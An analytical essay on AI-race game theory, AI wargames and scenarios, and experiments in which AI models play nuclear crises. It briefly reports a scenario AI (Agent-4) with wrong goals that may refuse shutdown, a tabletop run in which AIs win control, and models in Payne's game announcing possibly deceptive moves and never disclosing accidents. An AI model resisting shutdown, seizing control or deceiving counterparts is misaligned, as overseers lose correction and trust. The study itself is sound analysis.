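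The coercion in Drexler's title is meant to overcome a rival's ignorance, habits and distrust. He borrows Schelling's distinction between a threat, which the speaker might prefer not to carry out, and a warning, which describes what the speaker would have good reason to do anyway. One state could warn another that an unlimited arms race might destroy them both, and that it would go on arming if the other refused a safer arrangement. Such a warning is easier to believe than a threat. Drexler adds that a state which understood the offer and still refused it would reveal something about its intentions. That inference is risky, because a frightened government might also refuse an offer it thought was a trick.

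Ronald Reagan met that kind of disbelief at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986. He offered to share the missile defences the United States was trying to develop, so that neither country would need to fear the other's missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously from a country that would not even share equipment for dairies.

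## What do game-theoretic models of an AI race show?

Gorbachev's disbelief helped sink a deal that both sides might have preferred to an arms race. Researchers mostly use game-theoretic models of an AI race to study whether rivals will go slowly when both would be safer doing so. The models' results differ widely, and a small example with invented numbers can produce several of them.

### A two-state game

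In one model, two states each decide whether to pause or to race for superintelligence. If both pause, each gets 0.5, as if they later shared a prize worth 1. If only one races, it wins the whole prize unless there is a catastrophe, which has a 15 percent chance. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, but the greater haste raises the chance of catastrophe to 20 percent. The loser gets nothing if there is no catastrophe. If there is one, each state loses *D*, whoever caused it.

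A state that races alone can expect a payoff of 0.85 − 0.15*D*, while its rival can expect −0.15*D*. If both race, each can expect 0.4 − 0.2*D*.

| The state | Its rival | *D* = 1 | *D* = 5 | *D* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.65 |
| Pauses | Races | −0.15 | −0.75 | −1.50 |
| Races | Races | 0.20 | −0.60 | −1.60 |

When *D* is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised this kind of game at RAND in 1950, and Albert Tucker gave it its name and its story of two suspects questioned separately. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 0.70 rather than 0.50 if its rival pauses, and 0.20 rather than −0.15 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 0.20, though each would have got 0.50 if both had paused. A promise to pause has little credibility because each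 state would gain by breaking it.

When *D* is 5, the game is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them chases a hare. If its rival pauses, a state does better by pausing (0.50) than by racing (0.10). If its rival races, it does better by racing (−0.60) than by pausing (−0.75). Both pausing and both racing are therefore Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither state would gain by changing only its own choice. Both states prefer the outcome in which they both pause, but each needs some confidence that the other will pause before choosing to do so.

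When *D* is 10, a state should pause even if it knows its rival is racing. It will probably lose the prize, but racing too would raise the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points, which outweighs an even chance of winning. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at a *D* of about 2.3, and above 8 pausing is the best choice whatever the rival does.

One way to interpret *D* is by how much risk a leader would take to avoid certain defeat. If *D* is 1, the leader would accept up to an even chance of catastrophe in exchange for victory the rest of the time. If *D* is 5, the limit is one chance in six, and if it is 10, one in eleven. The trust needed in a stag hunt also depends on *D*. If *D* is 3, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 71 percent likely to pause, but if *D* is 5, 27 percent is enough.

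### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, circulated in 2013 and published in 2016) models a race among any number of teams that can skimp on safety. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 percent.

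A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity, *e*, if another team wins safely. When *e* is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety level, *s*, by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's victory. But the cut also raises the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* equals µ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*. More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely. A higher µ makes it less likely, because capability then matters more and a team gains less by cutting safety.

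Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know more. When µ is 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about capability raises the risk because teams use it to decide when to gamble. A team that knows it is weak cuts its safety level to compensate. If everyone's capability is public, the leader knows how careful it can be without losing its lead, so it takes more risk when the second team is close behind. However, when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability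 and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals.

This result may not contradict Sarah Kreps, who wanted governments to watch each other's progress, because the teams in this model choose once and cannot react. They can use information about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up. The model also has no agreements that teams could check and no attacks that they could start by mistake. A disaster in the model is never worse than the worst case of a rival's victory. At full enmity, a team considers the two equally bad, which is like setting *D* to 0 in the two-state game.

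### Dilemma or stag hunt?

In Abraham and colleagues' model, the danger of racing can outweigh the benefit of winning. The country that develops AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A country that stays cautious while its rival accelerates still has a chance *x*, below one half, of developing AGI first. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain exceeds the cost *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is less, the game is a coordination game like the stag hunt. With a first prize *A* of 10, a second prize *B* of 2 and a 25 percent chance that the cautious country wins (*x* = 0.25), the game changes from one type to the other at a cost of 2.

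In this model, a state whose rival races has no reason to pause, however harmful a catastrophe would be, because a second racing state adds nothing to the danger. The same is true in the two-state game if the chance of catastrophe stays at 15 percent when both states race. Against a racing rival, the payoff from racing is then 0.425 higher than the payoff from pausing, whatever the value of *D*. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results could change if a second racer increased the risk.

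Another model has many rounds, and countries earn returns from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Suppose that accelerating alone would raise a country's expected gain from AGI by 2, after subtracting the added danger. If each round has a 90 percent chance of passing without AGI, joint caution can last as long as it earns each country about 0.2 more per round than accelerating alone would. At 50 percent, caution has to earn 2 more per round. An agreement that holds while AGI seems distant may therefore fail as it gets closer.

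Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their view, racing risks a great-power war and the loss of control over the AI, and even a successful project would give a few people enough power to threaten democracy at home. A state should therefore prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, but it may still race for fear that its rival will. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it races, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it races. An agreement that brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent would change that decision.

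Katzke and Futerman use illustrative payoffs in which a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification can be far from perfect and still be enough, and that a state needs less trust the more it prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race.

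But the trust a state needs in its rival also depends on how much it would lose by holding back alone. If a lone racer gets 9 and the state that held back gets −8, with the other payoffs unchanged, the required chance that the rival will hold back rises from 11 to 90 percent. These payoffs may fit the race better if the winner gains the decisive military advantage that Katzke and Futerman assume.

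They are also more hopeful about inspection than Vaynman and Volpe, whose criteria they borrow. They agree that arms control for AI in general would probably fail. But they expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project apart from civilian AI, because it would need the largest data centres and no economy would depend on it before it succeeded. They concede that this may change if developers learn to spread training over many sites or need much less computing power.

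### Four strategic worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds the possibility that one state is ahead. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and equals 1 if the winner takes everything. If there is a catastrophe, everyone loses *D*. A state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time, while a state that pauses and wins never does. In the main case, when two equal states compete and one pauses, racing raises the other's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

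Let *P* be the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and *s* the 0.85 chance that a racer's victory is safe. *B* measures how much racing helps, and is 1.5 in the main case. A state should pause if its rival pauses when

*D* ≥ *WP*(1 − e^−*B*) / (1 − *s*) − 1,

and should pause even if its rival races when

*D* ≥ *WPs*(e^*B* − 1) / (1 − *s*) − 1.

For equal states in a winner-takes-all race, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9, close to those in the two-state game. Below the first threshold, both states race (Preemption). Between the two, they face a stag hunt (Trust). Above the second, both pause (Safe Harmony).

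The fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state has a lead. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, and *D* is 3, the leader should pause whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard should race, because it has little chance otherwise. With this lead, once *D* passes 3.6, the laggard also does better to pause, and neither state needs to trust the other.

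Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. Their formulas support a narrower claim, because a "pause" in the model still ends with one state winning, only more slowly and safely. A ban that left nobody with superintelligence would have different payoffs. They base the 15 percent on surveys that asked AI researchers how likely terrible outcomes were, not how much a pause would reduce the risk.

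The paper also argues that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes. Most of this evidence comes from Western countries, and little of it shows how the leaders who would make the decision weigh catastrophe against defeat. Two of the paper's contributors work at the Future of Life Institute, which called in October 2025 for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is wide agreement that it can be done safely.

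### The disaster that cancels out

In the two-state game, the states stop racing if the potential catastrophe is bad enough. By contrast, David Tan finds in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when a state deploys AGI.

Suppose that AGI is worth *V*, costs *I* to deploy and stays under control with probability π, and that the follower gets a share *S* of the value. The leader's expected payoff is (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the follower's is *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*. A state deploys once leading is better than following. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both payoffs and cancels, so the threshold is *V* = *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π).

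If the cost is 10, the chance of control is 80 percent and the winner takes everything, a state deploys once AGI is worth 12.5. But if *D* is 100, the leader expects a net gain from deploying only when AGI is worth more than 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where states deploy even though they expect a net loss. If *D* rises to 1,000, the region extends from 12.5 to 262.5.

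The result depends on what a state thinks will happen if it holds back. Tan assumes that if a state doesn't lead, it follows a rival that deploys at the same level of risk, so waiting can never prevent the disaster. The disaster affects the state's choice again if there is some chance that the rival will also hold back and both will get nothing. The next table shows how valuable AGI must be in that case before a state deploys it.

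| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Threshold if *D* = 100 | Threshold if *D* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 15 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 137.5 |
| 0% | 37.5 | 262.5 |

Even a one-in-ten chance of mutual restraint makes a state much more cautious about the larger disaster. Abraham and colleagues make a similar point. Tan replies that they describe the choice before a race begins, whereas he is concerned with a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. That assumption may hold in the last weeks of a close race, but it is less convincing for the years before, when a state can still see its rival slow down.

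A state is more willing to deploy AGI if it believes it is more careful than its rival. If it thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of staying under control and its rival's has a 75 percent chance, its threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25 when *D* is 100. When *D* is 1,000, it would deploy even a worthless AGI to keep its rival from going first. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of several heads of AI companies. He also predicts that a serious accident would not by itself slow the race, because it would mainly persuade people that *D* was large.

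One of his remedies is a deposit that a developer would forfeit if it deployed AGI without independent safety certification. The deposit would have to be 2*D* to make the leader as cautious as someone who cared equally about both players. He admits that nobody could pay this if *D* meant global ruin. The other is to share the prize. In the example with a *D* of 100, guaranteeing the follower 40 percent of the prize would raise the threshold from 12.5 to 62.5 and eliminate the suicide region. But a winner with a decisive strategic advantage might refuse to hand over the share, which is the commitment problem behind preventive war.

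### Does waiting make anyone safer?

Much of the disagreement between these models comes from their assumptions about waiting. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady pace. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that limit, a disaster could happen at any time and end both companies' profits.

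In the simplest version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, two equal companies both do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing ahead of it if the danger of getting ahead is high enough. For example, if racing would raise profits by 10 percent a year and safety research moves at half the companies' top speed, both do better with restraint when the annual chance of disaster is above 5 percent. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and when the danger is high, only restraint is. Greater danger encourages restraint in this model because waiting gives safety research time to catch up.

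| Model | Effect of holding back | Does a worse disaster restrain a player? |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | No effect if the rival accelerates | Only if it expects the rival to be cautious |
| Roussel and colleagues | A careful player may win and prevent the disaster | Yes, above a threshold |
| Tan | No effect | No |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Safety research can catch up | Yes |

Transparency also works differently in Fudenberg and Koh's model than in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because companies can use information to respond to each other's moves, while Armstrong's teams choose only once. If a company can hide its progress for a time, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so Fudenberg and Koh find restraint harder to sustain.

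Waiting can also be dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes the danger of training a stronger system, whose properties nobody yet knows, from the danger of using a system, which grows each month. Delay gives safety research time to reduce both dangers, but it also adds months of use. If all the danger came from use and were the same at every level of capability, slower development would only add to the risk.

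In Gan's main scenario, delay greatly reduces the chance of catastrophe. Three racing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that best served the three companies together, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4 percent. The 18-month and 75 percent figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as a scenario rather than an estimate.

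Other models treat the risk as private. In *To regulate or not* (2019), only a developer that skips precautions can suffer a setback, and the more often it skips them, the more likely a setback becomes. A careless developer therefore bears its own risk, much as it would under Tan's deposit, and there is no risk to others for a deposit to offset. This assumption may suit a faulty product, but not an AI that escapes control and endangers everyone.

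### How large is the prize?

The outcome of the two-state game depends heavily on how much the loser keeps. If the winner of a safe race has to give the loser 40 percent, racing alone is worth 0.51 − 0.15*D* and being left behind is worth 0.34 − 0.15*D*. The game then stops being a prisoner's dilemma at a *D* of about 0.07 instead of 2.3, and pausing becomes each state's best choice, whatever the other does, above 1.2 instead of 8. At a *D* of 5, each state would therefore pause without having to trust the other.

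The published models agree more on the benefit of lowering the stakes of winning than on anything else. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, less enmity always reduces the risk, and in the one by Abraham and colleagues, a smaller gap between first and second prize makes cooperation easier. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, cutting the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Relatedly, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe in *Against racing to AGI* that a race needs a clearly defined goal, which is why there is no GDP race, and that losing is much less frightening if AI does not bring a decisive strategic advantage.

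Gan estimates how much of the danger comes from competition for the prize. Companies race partly to beat each other and partly because each bears only some of the harm its speed may cause. In the main scenario, where the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, competition for the prize accounts for about 65 percent of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, that share falls to 44 percent. These figures are averages because the result depends on which cause is removed first.

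In Gan's model, if every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the common pace. By contrast, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much by going faster.

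### Adding sabotage and war

In most of these models, the players choose only how fast to go and how careful to be. The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) builds a series of games in which the United States and China can also interfere with each other. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the situation less stable. Conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation appear only when the games include dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and AI with the wrong goals.

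This is discouraging for MAIM, because sabotage actually happens in Root's first game and leaves both countries worse off. The result for repeated play is more surprising, because in many games players who expect to meet again cooperate, since each can punish the other later. Abraham and colleagues find that this can work for AI too. Repetition evidently does not have the same effect in every model of the race, so it would be unwise to rely on it to produce cooperation.

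### How do the inputs compare with those of nuclear models?

The nuclear strategists used many of the same games. Schelling's payoffs for peace and surprise attack form a stag hunt, since each side prefers peace to a successful attack but would rather attack than be attacked. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* distinguishes building nuclear weapons from using them. Suppose that building them lowers a state's payoff by 1 but lets it take 2 from a rival that has none. Each state does better by building, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had built. That is a prisoner's dilemma, but the post argues that under mutual assured destruction, deciding whether to use the weapons is a stag hunt.

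The strategists often guessed at payoffs too, but they based their estimates of what weapons could do on evidence, and everyone understood why restraint kept a state alive. Tan makes this comparison. Under nuclear deterrence, a state that holds its fire expects to survive, so the worse a nuclear war would be, the more it must stand to gain before it strikes first.

Models of an AI race lack that foundation. The chance that a superintelligence escapes control, the value of getting it first and the speed a developer gains by skipping precautions are all guesses. The effect of one state's restraint on the total risk is also a guess, and it matters most to the results. In the two-state game, a second racer adds five percentage points of risk, and without that increase a state would have no reason to hold back alone, however bad the catastrophe. Surveys of experts cannot settle a difference that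 small, because experts disagree by far more than that about the total risk.

### What can a model with unmeasured payoffs establish?

A model can disprove a claim about what must happen, even if nobody knows the real payoffs. In the two-state game, racing is not always in a state's interest when *D* exceeds 2.3, which contradicts some critics of a moratorium who say that it always is, whatever the danger. In Tan's model, a rational government can choose to risk extinction for an advantage if each side is sure that the other will deploy, though some people find it obvious that no rational government would.

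Models can also show whether a change would increase or reduce danger. The case for shrinking the winner's prize, like the case for survivable nuclear forces, does not depend on exact numbers. It holds across models that differ in much else, so it is stronger than a result from any one of them. The effect of information is much less certain, because it depends on whether players can respond to what they learn. More competitors usually mean more danger, both in Armstrong and colleagues' work and in Gan's calibrated examples, but there are exceptions, so breaking up or merging AI companies could have unexpected effects.

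A government cannot learn from a model which game it is in, because that depends on how much the other side's leaders fear catastrophe compared with defeat, and those leaders have reason to misrepresent it. In the two-state game with a *D* of 1, for example, a state that means to race gets 0.70 if its rival pauses and only 0.20 if the rival doesn't, so it would gain by convincing its rival that it was too frightened to race.

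## What can scenarios and wargames tell us about events with no precedent?

The designer of a political-military game can let the players decide much of what each side wants, which the modeller has to specify in a mathematical model of an AI race. Teams play governments in an invented crisis and decide what to do without seeing each other's plans. A control team then works out the consequences and describes the new situation. A scenario is a written account of how events might unfold, and it can open a game or stand alone. Nuclear strategists used both games and scenarios, and so do people who study advanced AI.

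### Games in the Cold War

Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier of RAND ran four political games in 1955 and 1956. Specialists on each country wrote its government's moves, and referees could reject moves the real government could not make. The referees also introduced events outside the players' control, such as a leader's death. In 1959 Goldhamer and Speier wrote that the games had given players a feel for the pressures on officials and had exposed gaps in RAND's knowledge. They considered games much less useful for forecasting events or testing a strategy.

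Schelling ran games about Berlin for American officials in September 1961, during the Berlin crisis. He and his assistants kept inventing provocations, but the players kept finding ways to avoid a fight. In Proud Prophet, a Pentagon game in 1983, the American side tried limited nuclear strikes and the result was all-out nuclear war, according to Paul Bracken, who took part. The games had different players, rules and crises, so their results can't be combined into an estimate of how often a crisis would end in war.

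Schelling valued games for a different reason. He wrote that an analyst, however clever, cannot "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him", whereas an opponent in a game may do one of those things.

Some wargames look prophetic in hindsight, but people have forgotten most of the games that events contradicted. People remember SIGMA II, a Pentagon game about Vietnam, because the war went much as the game had. Senior officials, including John McNaughton, played it in September 1964. Bombing did not make the North Vietnamese team give way, and the American team was drawn into sending more and more troops. The real bombing campaign began within six months.

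### Games about advanced AI

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game that simulates an AI race over many years. Players act as the United States, China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, and choose which technologies and policies to pursue. In 2024 its organisers analysed what facilitators had seen in 43 games over four years. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. Players did reach agreements, but these were often fragile. Weak cybersecurity could also change who was ahead in the race.

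The finding about cooperation matches several of the mathematical models, but it isn't independent evidence, because the game's designers decided how dangerous unsafe AI would be and how many resources safety research would take, much as a modeller chooses payoffs. The finding also depends on what the facilitators remember. The game is more informative about matters its rules leave open, such as how players try to cheat on an agreement. Its list of actors is also out of date, and few designers would have thought to include DeepSeek before it surprised Washington in January 2025.

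RAND's games are much shorter. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) explain that each scenario is both an acute crisis for the United States and a "signpost" on the way to a world transformed by AI. A simulated national security adviser leads the players through each scenario. The exercises take their name, "Day After", from RAND's early-1990s games about the spread of nuclear weapons.

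*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that RAND ran four times, with players acting as the most senior members of the National Security Council. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts. That scenario began with the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped to create, which led to a pandemic.

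RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours in about a year, which works out to about 13 players per two-hour game. RAND's page *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total at "hundreds" and describes the games as a way to prepare decision-makers, anticipate risks and test strategies. Officials can discover in two hours that they have no plan for a crisis, but a game that short can't show how they would behave after months of exhaustion, leaks and pressure from voters.

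Even many runs of a wargame would not give the odds of a real event, because they only show how often the event happens in the game. If an event never happens in four runs, its chance of happening in any one run could still be as high as 53 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That limit falls to 26 percent after ten runs without the event and to 7 percent after 43. If a rule of the game makes the event too easy or too hard, more runs will not correct the error.

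*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) presents eight scenarios for a world with AGI. RAND summarised three of them in a newsletter. In "The New '90s", centralised development of AGI strengthens the United States and leaves others behind. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens US rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", the world stops developing AGI after a large malfunction.

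These scenarios have no dates, so events cannot yet confirm or refute them. Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to American ones, as one would expect under "Cold War 2", and no malfunction has led to a worldwide halt. The scenarios are mainly useful for checking plans. Advocates of a policy that works only in "The New '90s" should say that it depends on an American lead.

### How has *AI 2027* held up?

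In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario in the field. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and dates most of the events. According to the summary reposted by Manuel, the scenario is its authors' best guess, based on trend extrapolation, wargames, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. The work involved roughly 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people, according to an unofficial teaching walkthrough.

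Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. It correctly predicted that chatbots would become widespread and useful, but it also predicted that AI would not match expert players of the board game Diplomacy until 2025. Researchers at Meta reported human-level play in 2022.

The main dates in *AI 2027* are still ahead. According to Inference Magazine's review of the scenario, automated research engineers arrive by January 2027, and by June human researchers no longer contribute. The scenario also had AI speeding up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by half in early 2026 and tripling it in January 2027. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, which falls between those figures. Although METR's estimate measures capabilities rather than algorithmic progress, the scenario's timetable looks far more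 reasonable than many readers thought in 2025.

Its forecast about China has been less accurate. In the scenario, Beijing brings most of the country's AI research into one national project in mid-2026. CNAS and Brookings instead say China has several aims for AI, of which AGI is only one.

So far, events have mostly tested the part of the story that continues existing trends. The later part, in which governments and AI systems react to one another, is still untested. The tabletop exercises probably mattered more for that part. A detailed story is also less likely than any single step in it. If ten steps each had an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have about an 11 percent chance of happening.

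Two scenarios from the AI Futures Project show how much a story can depend on a few assumptions. In one ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain discovers that its best model, Agent-4, has the wrong goals and shuts it down. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* changes two main assumptions, including the assumption that Agent-4 accepts the shutdown, and the story unfolds very differently.

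The group's tabletop games are just as sensitive. In one run, the designers made the American government unusually competent and frightened of AI, and the humans won easily by agreeing on a pause. In another, they gave those qualities to China, and the AIs won easily. China had much less leverage over the leading companies in that game. The contrast makes it worth studying what China could do if it wanted a pause and Washington didn't. But two runs cannot answer that question, especially since the designers decided how much leverage China had.

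### Three AI models in a nuclear crisis

Political-military games are expensive because they need experts to gather in one room. AI models can play at any time, and researchers have begun to use them in place of experts. George Mason University's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), for example, reports on a NATO wargame set in the Arctic that tested whether AI could usefully play the enemy.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had 1,944 warheads and better technology, while State Beta had 347 warheads and a much larger army. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

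On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its own intended move, which could be a lie, and then chose what to do. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options, adapted from Kahn's ladder, that ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The models received descriptions of the options but not the numbers Payne used to rank them. Moves at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and only the side responsible was told that this was an accident.

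The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
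| Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Games in which it reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Games in which it reached strategic nuclear war | 0 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when there was a deadline. It announced restraint, kept to it and lost when there was no deadline, but with one it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in every game and won most of them. Gemini was the only model to choose strategic nuclear war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because accidents turned its lesser nuclear moves into all-out attacks. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing badly.

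Payne reports that 95 percent of games saw tactical nuclear use and that 76 percent reached strategic threats. The 95 percent figure can include threats as well as nuclear use, because it counts every move ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, and a threat to destroy cities ranks above such a strike. In three cases a state made a strategic threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

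Counting by game also makes such moves look more common than they were. Payne's appendix lists 28 such moves that were followed by another turn, or 4 percent of the roughly 650 choices in the tournament. Even if every final-turn choice had also been such a move, the share would be only 11 percent.

### Schelling, Kahn and Jervis

The models' reasoning used concepts similar to Schelling's. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, which built trust, but often went further than announced once nuclear weapons were involved. Gemini described its unpredictability as a deliberate tool, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because Payne's briefing had described Beta's leader as unpredictable.

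The results look worse for Schelling's account of threats. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of all nuclear moves, and after 14 or 18 percent of moves at the level of tactical use or above, depending on which of Payne's counts one uses. The models also made 285 explicit conditional threats, and opponents de-escalated after 27 percent of them. But Payne gives no comparable figure for turns without a threat, so it is unclear whether threats made opponents more or less likely to back down. These counts also would not include deterrence that worked before a crisis began.

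The rules are a more serious problem, because a state that launched an all-out attack could gain enough territory to win at once, before its victim had another turn. The game recorded mutual destruction only if both sides launched on the same turn. Brodie and Schelling thought that fear of retaliation restrained a state considering an attack, but in this game retaliation could come too late to affect the result. The risks the models took therefore provide little evidence about deterrence between states with secure second-strike forces.

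Payne finds support for Kahn's idea that the side more willing to escalate has an advantage, but the scoring guaranteed much of that result because it gave territory to whoever escalated further. More interestingly, the models often crossed the line between conventional and nuclear war, which Kahn thought the clearest limit available. They recognised that line in their reasoning but treated all-out war as the limit that mattered.

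The evidence for Jervis is the strongest because the scoring influenced it less. GPT-5.2 tended to expect its opponents to be more restrained than they were. Gemini twice dismissed GPT-5.2's warnings as bluffs just before a devastating attack. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Although the instructions prompted the models to consider revealing accidents, no model ever told its opponent that a move had been unintended, and opponents took the accidents for aggression. Spirals were not inevitable, however. In a scenario about the credibility of alliances, Claude and Gemini reached strategic threats within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

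A race to superintelligence may resemble the games with a deadline. A government that expected its rival to gain a permanent advantage next year would believe it had little time left to act, the situation that worries writers on preventive war. Payne's results fit that worry, but the games with deadlines also had their own scenarios. In one, players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another, that their government would fall if they lost. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

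The sample is also small. GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games against other models but lost all four games without a deadline. If its wins had fallen at random among the twelve games, this would happen about 3 percent of the time, so the pattern is suggestive. Claude's record of eight wins in twelve is much less suggestive, since a player with even chances in every game would do at least as well 19 percent of the time.

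### Do AI players resemble human leaders?

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a different design in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* and got very different results. They presented 76 written crises to eight models, including GPT-5.2, and asked each model to recommend one of five responses, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. Each model recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers, but a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 percent. Because the models faced no opponent and could not win territory, the low rate of nuclear use suggests that much of the escalation in Payne's games came from the contest itself.

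The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times and got the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the crises. In 24 percent of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea, compared with 10 percent when advising the United States. The gap could reflect stereotypes in the training data or real differences in doctrine, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

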